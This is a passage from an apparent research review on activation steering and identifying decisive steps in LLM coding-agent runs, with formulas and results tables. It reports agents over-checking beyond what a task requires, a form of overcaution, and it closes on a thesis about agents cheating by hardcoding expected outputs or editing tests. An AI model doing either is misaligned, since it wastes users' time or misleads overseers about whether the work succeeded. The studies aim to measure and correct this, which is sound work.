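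Δ<sub>t</sub> = V(h<sub>t−1</sub>) − V(h<sub>t</sub>)

The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. On average, each run took 331 continuations to analyse.

In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in a plotting library. Of 32 continuations started after step 5, 9 succeeded. The agent then decided that the bug was in a different part of the code and, at step 6, ran a harmless file search. None of the 32 continuations started after that step succeeded. The agent's change of mind caused the drop, and nothing in the search output would have alerted an observer.

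This was fairly typical. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. In four-fifths of the decisive steps, the agent only read files or other information. The run passed a point of no return a median of six steps after the decisive step. From then on, the researchers could be fairly confident that the chance of success was below 15%.

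Visible signs of trouble usually came well after the decisive step. In 40 of the runs, the agent met an explicit failure, such as a failing test, after its first edit. In the paper's run-by-run data, the decisive step came before that failure in 32 of the 40 runs, and the median gap across all 40 was 23 steps. Part of this gap comes from the definition of a failure signal, which excludes errors before the first edit.

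However, the outcome often didn't depend on a single step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell over many steps, and no one step accounted for half of the total loss. The location of the largest drop is also uncertain. In simulations, the procedure for finding it identified the correct step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Some late losses also reflect a shortage of steps, since each continuation had only those left from the original limit of 100.

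Reading the record of a run is a poor substitute for these restarts. Four AI judges tried to name the first mistake in each failed run, but they identified the decisive step in only 7 of their 162 labels. The agent's chance of success did not fall at two-thirds of the labelled steps that the researchers tested. The two newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

The researchers calculated that restarting runs once a fresh start was clearly more likely to succeed would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that nobody restarted a run that was going to succeed. Restarting at the steps the judges named would lower it by 3 to 8 points. Of 240 actual restarts at the better moments, 39% succeeded, compared with 26% of continuations from the same points.

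### Silent forks

Some moments change how an agent behaves without affecting whether it succeeds. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more checking than a task requires. Suppose an agent has run the one test it was asked to run, and the test passed. It can submit its work or run the test again, and the work is correct either way. The paper uses the term "silent fork" for a step like this, where every likely next action leads to the same outcome but some are excessive.

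A rule-based checker found these forks by going through successful runs and marking the first action beyond what the task required. In runs by Qwen3.5-4B, the median fork came after two actions. At 316 of 317 forks, neither option changed the code. Runs with excessive checking succeeded about as often as the others, at 98% and 97%, so these forks did not mark the start of later failures.

In 264 of the 317 cases, an acceptable action turned up within 12 fresh attempts from the same point. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of good and excessive actions at the forks. On new tasks that didn't say how much to check, the share of runs with disproportionate checking fell from 70% to 59%, and the median run time fell from 143 to 90 seconds. Training on pairs from random steps reduced the share only to 68%. This suggests that forks are the right place to correct the behaviour, but the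 correction was made by changing the model's weights, and nobody has yet reported intervening at these forks during a run.

A clearer instruction might do more. Four leading models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, continued runs from the same forks. At one common type of fork, they chose excessive actions 81% to 91% of the time when the task didn't say how much to check, and 1% to 27% of the time when it did. The two ranges are based on different ways of counting actions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

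Silent forks show why measuring success can miss important moments. If an agent finishes its task by reading files it should have left alone, the run still counts as a success, so a search for steps that change the success rate would miss the step where the agent went too far.

### What changes in a long run

Most of the evidence for decisive tokens comes from single answers to math problems, and agent runs differ in ways that could weaken the case for selective intervention. Tool results can expose a bad decision or lead to a good one. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file at its third step, found the number it needed and fixed the bug. In a second version of the run, it read the documentation instead and failed. One pair of runs doesn't prove that this choice made the difference, as the paper notes, but it shows how an outcome can depend on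 what a tool returns.

Tool results could also help an agent recover from a wrong turn. In the restart experiments, the agent's chances clearly rose again in only 2 of the 47 runs. But all 47 runs had failed, so the sample leaves out every run in which the agent recovered and finished the task. It is still unknown how often tool results improve an agent's chances after a wrong turn.

For many tasks, no moment during the run matters much. Of the 150 tasks that Shen, Tang and colleagues started with, the agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found that, for agents that search for the files relevant to a bug, results varied mainly with the task and much less with the step. The effects of individual steps were too weak to locate with eight continuations from each of 190 points, but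 such small samples can miss real effects. At a success rate near 50%, the difference between two points with eight continuations each has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

The concentration of important tokens near the start may not carry over to agent runs either. Each step of a run has its own opening, and no one has tested whether the start of the run or the start of each step matters more. In the 40-step example, two fixed tokens at the start of the run would be 2 of 12,000 written tokens, while two at the start of every step would be 80. Selecting 4% of all written tokens, as in the mathematics studies, would mean 480 tokens, or an average of 12 per step.

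An operator would also have to recognise a decisive moment while the run is under way. The studies of disagreement identified these moments by running a better model at every token, which an operator can't do if the agent already uses the best model available. The restart experiments needed hundreds of continuations and a test of whether the task had succeeded.

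## Rules that choose which tokens to steer

Without a better model to identify the decisive tokens, a gate can either choose tokens at random or use what the agent's own model computes as it writes. The possible signals are the model's uncertainty about the next token, the match between the current activation and the target behaviour, and that match averaged over recent tokens. The evidence comes mostly from models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and replies of at most a few hundred tokens. One method that steers only at paragraph breaks has been tested on reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

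### The gates in a matched comparison

Eshraghi and colleagues compared gates that differ only in the tokens they choose. They steered the 16th layer of two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, either to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic or to make neutral text express fear or sadness. A separate classifier scored continuations of up to 128 tokens. The behavioural shift is the change in score from the unsteered model.

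The random gate steers each token with a probability equal to the budget. One entropy gate steers tokens where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, and another steers tokens where that uncertainty has just risen. Both entropy gates use the uncertainty from the previous token, because they act in the middle of the network, before the model has computed its next prediction.

The other two gates read alignment, which is the projection of the activation h<sub>t</sub> onto a direction u:

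s<sub>t</sub> = h<sub>t</sub>·u

Here u is the steering vector, with its sign chosen so that a higher s<sub>t</sub> means closer to the desired behaviour. The simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers a token if s<sub>t</sub> ≤ τ, regardless of earlier tokens. Threshold corrections also act below a boundary, but CFP's τ is set from the budget, so a budget of 20% selects roughly the least aligned 20% of tokens. The researchers set τ on separate prompts with steering switched on. In the test, every gate's share of steered tokens stayed within 4 percentage points of its budget.

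The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a short memory. It first expresses alignment in standard deviations from its usual average, then computes how far the token falls short of a setpoint s*:

ŝ<sub>t</sub> = (s<sub>t</sub> − μ)/σ

e<sub>t</sub> = s* − ŝ<sub>t</sub>

A running average ē<sub>t</sub> records recent shortfalls, and both quantities set the probability of steering the token:

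ē<sub>t</sub> = (1 − β)·ē<sub>t−1</sub> + β·e<sub>t</sub>

p<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>0</sub> + κ<sub>p</sub>·e<sub>t</sub> + κ<sub>i</sub>·ē<sub>t</sub>, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The constant β sets how quickly older values lose weight in the average. κ<sub>p</sub> weights the current shortfall and κ<sub>i</sub> weights recent ones, and the researchers adjust p<sub>0</sub> to meet the budget. Engineers call this design a proportional-integral controller and use it in devices such as thermostats.

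### CLABS by hand

The experiments used s* = 0.75, κ<sub>p</sub> = 1, κ<sub>i</sub> = 0.2 and β = 0.2. In an illustrative example with p<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, tokens on target have an alignment of 0.75, so their shortfall is 0, and tokens off target have an alignment of 0.25, so their shortfall is 0.5. Only the third token is off target in a brief dip, while every token from the third onwards is off target in a sustained drift.

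| Token | Dip: ŝ | Dip: ē | Dip: chance of steering | Drift: ŝ | Drift: ē | Drift: chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.116 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.113 | 0.25 | 0.244 | 0.649 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.051 | 0.110 | 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.659 |

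At the fourth token of the drift, for example, ē = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the chance of steering is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.636. If the drift went on, the chance would level off at 0.70. (The example keeps the alignments fixed, although steering should raise them.)

On average, CLABS steers 1.2 tokens in the dip and 2.8 in the drift. Almost all of this difference comes from the current shortfall. Removing the memory by setting κ<sub>i</sub> to 0 would lower the averages only to 1.1 and 2.6. At these settings, CLABS is therefore close to a randomised version of CFP.

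### Results at equal budgets

CFP and CLABS produced the largest shifts of all the gates on both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, their shifts were two to three times those of the random and entropy gates. The differences between gates shrank as the budget grew, because at large budgets every gate steers nearly every token. On the two emotion targets, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect by steering about half the tokens. Both gates also beat a written instruction except at the smallest budgets, but this comparison is weak because base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

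To measure the side effects of steering, the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered 200 ordinary requests in up to 256 tokens each. They measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing. Two AI judges also compared each reply with the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered, GPT-5 mini | Preferred to unsteered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
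|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43% | 45% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50% | 52% |
| Half, by high entropy | 28.1 | 54% | 54% |
| Half, by CFP | 24.5 | 57% | 56% |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 | 56% | 56% |

Even a good gate could not remove every drawback of steering. When the researchers steered towards fear, both judges preferred the unsteered reply to the CLABS reply at every budget, because fearful answers tend to stray from the question.

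The comparison does not control for how strongly each token is steered. After steering a token, the software keeps its projection on the steering vector between 0 and 40. The toxicity vector on Gemma subtracts 35. Ignoring a further rescaling step, a token with a projection of 35 falls by the full 35, but one with a projection of 10 falls by only 10. CFP and CLABS favour tokens with larger projections, so some of their gain may come from stronger steering per token. That may still be an advantage for an operator who counts steered tokens.

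The case for memory is also weaker than the case for reading alignment. In a test with 64-token outputs and half the tokens steered, a constant steering probability reduced toxicity by 0.12 on the classifier's scale. Using only recent shortfalls reduced it by 0.15, using only the current shortfall by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. Adding memory to the current shortfall therefore gained 0.03, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.02 between random seeds.

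### When the feedback is stable

Feedback can make things worse. A controller that reacts too strongly can overshoot, correct in the opposite direction and keep swinging. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS avoids this under a simple model of how steering affects alignment:

ŝ<sub>t+1</sub> = φ·ŝ<sub>t</sub> + (1 − φ)·b + g·m<sub>t</sub> + noise

Here φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of one token's alignment that carries over to the next, b is the level alignment returns to without steering, and m<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the token is steered. The steering gain g is how much steering the current token raises the next token's alignment.

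The theorem requires the reaction to the current shortfall to be no stronger than the natural carry-over. It also requires the reaction to recent shortfalls to stay below a limit, which is higher for longer memories. The average shortfall then settles quickly at a fixed level, and random variation around that level stays bounded. The level is usually not zero, because past shortfalls gradually fade from the memory, so it reduces a lasting shortfall without removing it.

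Both conditions hold whenever g is no larger than φ at the settings used in the experiments. An operator would have to estimate g and φ for each model and behaviour.

The proof also assumes that p<sub>t</sub> never reaches 0 or 1. With κ<sub>p</sub> = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment can move the probability from 0 to 1. If alignments are roughly normally distributed, fewer than four in ten tokens would fall in the range the theorem covers.

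A constant g is also a rough approximation. CLABS reads and steers the same layer, so steering can change the next reading only by changing which word the model writes. Steering probably has no effect at most tokens and a large effect at a few. Eshraghi and colleagues say the theorem certifies the linear approximation, not real text generation, so the practical case for CLABS depends on the experiments.

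### Going back after a late detection

A gate that reacts to bad text may act too late, since the model tends to continue what it has already written. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) address this by going back a few tokens before steering. After each token, their method, FASB, runs simple classifiers on 24 of the model's attention heads and averages their estimates of the probability that the reply has gone wrong. If the average passes a threshold, FASB deletes the last 10 tokens and steers everything from that point to the end of the reply, with a strength proportional to the average at the moment of detection.

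The main test used Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Steer every reply at the same strength | 76.1 |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Steer after detection without going back | 62.1 |
| Go back 10 tokens after detection (FASB) | 80.6 |
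| Go back to the beginning after detection | 81.6 |
| Finish the reply, then check it and rewrite it if necessary | 82.0 |

Going back 10 tokens requires generating 10 extra tokens per corrected reply. Rewriting finished replies roughly doubles the number of tokens generated for each corrected reply and gains less than two points.

These results support going back, but they are weaker evidence for detecting errors in the middle of a reply. At a threshold of 0.4, FASB corrected 407 replies. In 304 of them, it intervened at the first check, after 10 tokens, and deleted the whole reply so far. With a threshold of 0, which makes it restart and steer practically every reply, the score was still 78.2. Choosing which replies to correct therefore added only about two points.

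The low score for steering without going back, 62.1, is also hard to interpret. At a threshold of 0.9, FASB should rarely have intervened, so its score should have been close to the unsteered 66.5, but it was 54.9. Something other than steering probably differed between the two tests, so the 62.1 doesn't prove that late steering is worse than none.

### Steering only at paragraph breaks

Some behaviours begin at places in the text that software can recognise without reading activations. Reasoning models often start a new paragraph with "Wait" and check their work again, even when the answer is already right. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tries to shorten this reasoning by steering only the token that ends each paragraph, starting after the 256th token. This rule doesn't predict whether a check is coming.

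Vitenko trained one model to describe activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. At 35 points in one piece of reasoning, just before the model expressed doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict that the model would continue its derivation. The steering vector is the average difference between the original and edited activations. On the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector is as long as the activation it changes.

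On GSM8K, steering cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it cut tokens by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.1 points. Random vectors of the same length did not shorten the reasoning. But asking the model to solve problems concisely cut tokens by 34.9% on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy, so steering has only a modest advantage over a prompt on easy problems.

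The losses were larger on competition problems, where checking matters more. Accuracy there fell by 3 to 7 points in four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. A classifier could partly predict whether the next check would correct a wrong answer, ranking a useful check above another case 84% of the time. Yet neither of the two selective versions of the method that Vitenko tried improved the balance between length and accuracy.

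VERS also provides some of the best evidence on how steering behaves in long outputs. The main model's answers to MATH-500 averaged about 5,600 tokens without steering and 3,800 with it. An earlier test steered every paragraph break and removed 99% to 100% of the doubtful paragraphs, with no decline between the first paragraph and the 50th. Vitenko then ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the steering. For 99.1% of later tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%. The altered entries in the key-value cache therefore had little effect on later text, and the method worked because the steering was applied again at each new break.

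### Learning a strength for each token

The gates so far either steer a token or leave it alone. A softer rule can steer every token a little and some tokens a lot. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each steered layer to estimate the probability that an activation belongs to unwanted text. With a constant steering vector, their method, DSAS, becomes

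h' = h + q(h)·α·v

where q(h) is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1. An activation that looks harmless gets almost no push, so the operator can raise α without doing as much damage to ordinary text.

Training the classifier takes 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and running it adds about one dot product per token and layer. The researchers had no labels for individual tokens, so they trained it on the average activation of each sentence. They tested it on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. The table shows the average toxicity (%) of the replies at the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU scores by more than 3%.

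| Model | No steering | Constant steering | Constant steering with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

DSAS limits how much steering damages other abilities, not how many tokens are steered, so these results can't be compared directly with those for CFP and CLABS. If the classifier is no better than chance, its estimates stay near one half and DSAS steers every token at about half strength.

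### Choosing the dimensions as well

Even a well-timed push changes all the numbers in an activation, including many that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two filters that decide which of them to change. The first is fixed in advance. It keeps only the dimensions whose values reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text. The second works token by token. It models each dimension's values in the two kinds of text as two bell curves, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve:

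h' = h + α·q(h)·(m<sub>fixed</sub> ⊙ m<sub>token</sub>) ⊙ v

Each m term is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per dimension, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If one dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread, the second filter doesn't change it at any value below 1, even if the token as a whole looks toxic.

The filters need no training beyond computing averages and variances from the example texts. For each token, they add a few operations per dimension, similar to the computation needed to add the vector. On Gemma 3 4B, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.5% with DSAS and 0.5% with DSAS and both filters, under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. On Qwen 3 1.7B, the figures were 6.4%, 4.1% and 2.3%, and the token-by-token filter alone did slightly better, at 1.9%. That filter accounted for most of the gain overall, so knowing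 the current state of each dimension helped more than knowing which dimensions can carry the behaviour.

### Copying the timing of a written instruction

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) use prompts to decide when to steer. They ran the same reply through a model twice, once with an instruction in the prompt and once without. The difference in activations at each token is the instruction's effect on that token. An instruction to flatter the user had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others.

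Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, learns to reproduce this pattern without the instruction:

h' = h + α·max(0, w·h + c)·z

Here z is the steering vector, and the learned values w and c set the strength for each token. For each personality trait, the researchers generated up to 1,000 replies with the instruction in the prompt and discarded those that didn't follow it. They then trained the method to match the activations in the remaining replies. The trained method adds little computation beyond a dot product per token at each steered layer.

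Prompt Steering Replacement steers tokens where an instruction would have made a difference, whereas CFP steers tokens with low alignment. A comma or a file name may have low alignment only because it has nothing to do with the behaviour. Nobody has compared the two methods at a matched budget.

The next table shows how strongly three models displayed the traits on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In each column, the steered replies are as coherent as the prompted model's.

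| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, learned strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, learned strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Learning the strength clearly helped when the researchers steered one layer but made little difference when they steered every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute a constant push to the appropriate tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues steered only one layer, so the advantage of CFP and CLABS might also shrink when every layer is steered.

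Tone and character seem easier to imitate through steering than exact rules. On format instructions, such as writing a set number of sections, learned steering strengths at one layer achieved 55% to 66% compliance across four models, compared with 62% to 86% for the written instruction and 83% to 93% for both together. Some of these instructions contain a number, which a single vector per type of instruction can't express. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method replaces single instructions, not full system prompts, which limits its use in an agent whose prompt contains dozens of rules.

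### Over a run of 50,000 tokens

Researchers have not yet tested any of these gates on a long run with tools. If the agent in the earlier 40-step example took 50 steps, it would write 15,000 tokens (300 per step) and read 35,000 (700 per step).

CFP's gate might exceed a budget set on short prose, because its threshold is fixed and nothing limits how many tokens it steers. If 20% of tokens in the calibration text fall below the threshold but 60% of tokens in source code do, an agent that writes only code would have 9,000 tokens steered instead of 3,000. An operator could add a hard limit, but a limit for the whole run might be used up before a late problem appears. A limit of 60 tokens per step would avoid that, but it would also prevent extra steering in the steps that need it most. It seems better to start by calibrating the gate separately for prose, code and tool calls.

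Resetting CLABS between steps would make almost no difference at its published settings, because its memory is so short. With β = 0.2, the weight of a shortfall drops to about 1% after 20 more tokens, so drift in one step would stop affecting the controller within a sentence or two of the next. To respond to drift over ten steps, the controller would need a β of about 1/3,000. With a memory that long, resetting at every step would prevent it from ever registering more than about 10% of a persistent shortfall. But without resets, shortfalls from a finished part of the task would keep triggering steering, with half their weight left after about 2,100 written tokens.

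If the controller updated its memory on everything the model processes, including tool results, 70% of the long memory's content would come from text the agent didn't write. An angry bug report could then lower the measured alignment and trigger steering even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Feedback would not correct this, because steering can't change the words of a tool result. Freezing the memory while the model reads would limit the measurement to the agent's own behaviour. The operator could still steer the tokens in tool results, but would need a separate rule for them.

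The delay in VERS requires a similar choice about when to start counting tokens. If the count restarted at every step, only the last 45 of each step's 300 tokens could be steered. If it ran from the start of the task, the delay would end during the first step and have no further effect.

False alarms are the larger problem for FASB. Suppose its classifiers wrongly signal an error once in every 10,000 tokens. A 50-token answer would almost never have a false alarm, but a run with 15,000 written tokens would have a 78% chance of at least one. Because FASB stops checking after its first correction, it would then steer every token until the run ended. If it restarted the check at every step, a false alarm would affect only one step, and FASB would rewrite at most 500 tokens over the run. It could also catch a second error, if it did so before the software carried out the tool call.

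## Steering activations inside tool-use loops

Researchers have tested most gates and schedules on text that a model writes without interruption. An agent stops to call a tool every few hundred tokens and decides what to do next after each result, so it is natural to time interventions by step.

An agent's output also has to work as a command. An odd word does little harm in a chat reply, but a missing bracket or a wrong tool name can make a whole call fail. In a robotics example from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), strong fixed steering cut a robot-control model's task success from 71% to 27% when it targeted the height of movements, and to 2% when it targeted their speed. Adjusting the strength by feedback kept success at 71% or more, but changed the robot's behaviour much less than fixed steering did. A strength that worked in chat may also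 not suit an agent. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, found that agent use doubled one steering effect in some models and weakened it in others.

Most of the steering evidence here comes from language models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Some studies cover a single tool decision, and others cover coding runs of more than 200 steps.

### Correcting steps that drift

Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, steered coding agents away from overthinking and overacting. An agent overthinks when it keeps reasoning over information it already has, and overacts when it issues tool calls without taking in recent results or gathering new evidence. The researchers labelled each step as overthinking, overacting or calibrated, then found two directions in the model's activations, one pointing from calibrated steps towards overthinking and the other towards overacting.

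The two directions separated drifted steps from calibrated ones with an AUC of about 0.9, meaning that a random drifted step scores higher than a random calibrated one about 90% of the time. If both kinds of step have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a boundary two standard deviations above the calibrated average would catch about 43% of drifted steps and wrongly flag 2% of calibrated ones. In a 40-step run with four drifted steps, it would flag about two of the drifted steps and one calibrated step.

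During a run, TACT pulls drifted activations back towards the calibrated region. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method from its published description and give formulas for the correction. They first reduce an activation h to two coordinates, one per direction:

z = D·(h − μ) / σ

Here D contains the two directions, μ is the average activation in a calibration sample, and σ is the standard deviation along each direction. The method comes in two versions:

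Cap: z' = clip(z, −k, k)

Gate: z' = z + λ·(clip(z, −k, k) − z)

The clip function replaces values above k with k and values below −k with −k. Suppose k is 2 and an activation has an overthinking coordinate of 3. Cap moves it to 2. Gate moves it to 2.5 if λ is 0.5, and to 1.5 if λ is 1.5. Both versions leave coordinates between −2 and 2 unchanged. Both also raise coordinates below −2, which pushes activations that are unusually far from overthinking towards it. Luan and colleagues apply the correction at 10 of the model's 64 layers.

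Sui and colleagues tested TACT on three agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), and CLAW-Eval. The average share of tasks solved rose by 5.8 percentage points with Qwen3.5-27B and by 4.8 points with Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and agents needed up to 26% fewer steps to solve a task. These gains are relative to unsteered agents, so they show that the correction helps, but not that correcting only drifted steps works better than constant steering.

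### Adjusting the correction from step to step

Further investigation can help after an unfamiliar error but is wasteful once the agent has enough evidence. Luan and colleagues therefore argue that the best setting depends on the task and its stage. As a first check, they ran Gate on four SWE-bench tasks with five values of λ. The agent solved at most two tasks with any single value, but would have solved three with the best value for each task, chosen in hindsight. This is weak support, because an agent whose choices involve randomness might also solve different tasks when rerun with the same setting.

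Their online method chooses one of eight settings before every step. For each setting, it calculates where the correction would move the current activations, then computes a hint between 0 and 1 for how well they would stay within the calibrated band. It favours settings with high hints and good results on earlier tasks.

Learning from results is difficult because the agent only finds out at the end whether it solved the task, after many steps that may have used different settings. The method therefore learns from tasks in which it happened to use one setting throughout. It corrects that setting's score by the difference between the result and the sum of the hints, giving more weight to settings that it rarely uses for a whole task. It reuses the same random draws at every step of a task to make these single-setting tasks common.

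Luan and colleagues prove that the method earns less total reward than the best fixed setting by an amount that grows roughly with √(K·V), where K is the number of settings and V measures the errors in the hints. They assume that the reward of each setting at each step is fixed in advance, but in a real run, a correction at step 5 changes what the agent faces at step 6.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by Qwen3.5-27B. The "one setting per task" method learns from results but uses no hints.

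| Steering | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 28.1 |
| Cap, fixed | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| Cap, one setting per task | 62.0 | 31.5 |
| Cap, chosen at each step | 65.0 | 34.8 |
| Gate, fixed | 57.0 | 30.3 |
| Gate, one setting per task | 58.0 | 27.0 |
| Gate, chosen at each step | 63.0 | 32.6 |

Choosing at each step beat the fixed settings on both benchmarks, but by small margins. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, the lead over fixed Cap is two tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a 3-point lead is about one standard error if the agents attempted all 500 tasks independently. All seven rates there are whole percentages, which would be unlikely with 500 tasks, so the tests may have used fewer.

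It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from good timing, because part of it could come from correcting more strongly overall. If the calibrated band is the same for every setting, a tighter cap keeps activations closer to the middle and so never gets a lower hint than a looser one. The hints then always favour stronger correction, and only task results can favour a weaker one. Running the tightest cap as a fixed setting would test this explanation, but the fixed settings in the table are the ones that worked best in the original study.

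Learning from results probably contributed little on Terminal-Bench. In simulations, the method needed about 50,000 steps to overtake the one that kept a single setting per task. Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks allow at most 128 steps each, or 11,392 in total.

### Steering the decision to call a tool

Some agents fail because they don't call a tool when they need one. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that simple probes could detect this need almost perfectly from a model's activations (AUC above 0.99), even when the model went on to answer without a tool. The paper's Activation Steering Adapter uses such a probe to correct the decision about whether to call a tool just before the model starts writing.

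The method reads the activation of the last prompt token at one middle layer. A small classifier first picks one of four domains: mathematics, code, search or translation. That domain's probe then estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool, and the method changes the activation once:

h' = h + s·α·(v<sub>domain</sub> + β·v<sub>global</sub>)

Both vectors point from requests that need no tool towards requests that do, and β sets the weight of the vector shared by all domains. The sign s is +1 if p is above a threshold, −1 if p is below one minus that threshold, and 0 for the uncertain values in between. Steering, which is not applied during decoding, can therefore encourage a needed call or discourage an unneeded one.

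The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 4. The rates are consistent with a test set of 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that didn't.

| Condition | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls made | Calls naming a valid tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11% | 15% | 96% |
| Full method | 35% | 5% | 74% |
| Always push towards a call | 36% | 50% | 72% |
| Random direction | 10% | 8% | 94% |

Without the probe's sign, the push produced about as many needed calls but ten times as many unneeded ones. Even with the sign, the model missed nearly two-thirds of the needed calls, although the probe could identify almost all of them. Software could instead force the model to open a tool call whenever the probe predicts with high confidence that one is needed, but the main comparisons did not include this option.

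Steering also reduced the share of calls with valid formatting from 100% to 88%, and more calls named a tool that wasn't on the list. If 12% of an agent's calls were invalid, it would lose about five steps in a 40-step run, plus any needed to recover.

Each reply had at most 128 tokens and contained one decision, so the test provides little evidence about a full run. In a tool-use loop, the adapter could act again at the last token before each reply. But Wang and colleagues built their test set from user requests, whereas an agent usually decides what to do next after reading an error log or a file. Their control experiments varied the direction, probe and domain, but not when the steering happened.

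### Limiting the change in the next token

*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan et al., 2026) steers every token the agent writes, using a vector built for the current task. The method finds eight similar past tasks and compares activations from successful and failed runs. For longer tasks, it instead compares useful steps with bad steps in failed runs, such as repeated commands and actions that caused errors. The main direction of difference becomes the steering vector, which the method adds at three layers.

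To avoid pushing too hard, it compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering. It picks the largest strength from a fixed list that satisfies

KL(P ‖ P<sub>α</sub>) ≤ ε

where P is the original distribution, P<sub>α</sub> is the steered one and ε is the limit. Suppose the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%. A weak push changes these to 60% and 40%, a divergence of 0.02, and a stronger one to 40% and 60%, a divergence of 0.18. With ε at 0.1, the method would choose the weak push.

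This rule suits tool calls because it blocks changes where the model is almost certain of the next token, as it often is with brackets and tool names. It also blocks corrections where the model is confident but wrong. Lowering the probability of a mistaken choice from 95% to 40% produces a divergence of 0.70, far above the limit in the example.

The protection may cover only the start of a reply. Choosing the steering strength takes about 130 milliseconds before the model begins to write, and steering then adds no measurable delay per token. This suggests the method sets the strength once and doesn't check later tokens, including most of the tool call's syntax.

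Zhao and colleagues tested agents in four simulated environments: household tasks, web shopping, science experiments and a grid world. When they collected past runs, they set limits of 15 to 50 steps per run. The table shows the average score across the four environments.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| One vector for all tasks | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
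| Neural Procedural Memory | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflow | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Written workflow and Neural Procedural Memory | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The second row uses contrastive activation addition, the averaging method from the 2023 Llama 2 study. Another method with a fixed vector came closer to the unsteered scores. Matching the vector to the task clearly helped, but written instructions worked better on average, and combining them worked best.

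None of these comparisons concerns timing. The steering stays the same while the agent searches for an object, picks it up and puts it away, although these stages call for different behaviour. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave stage-dependent steering for future work.

### Steering away from test-passing shortcuts

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, compares steering a coding agent during prefill only with steering it throughout the sequence. A coding agent can cheat to make its tests pass by writing the expected outputs into the code or editing the tests. The thesis derives a "cheating direction" from contrasting examples and subtracts it from the activations. It uses ImpossibleBench, whose tasks contradict their own tests, so any solution that passes must violate the written specification.

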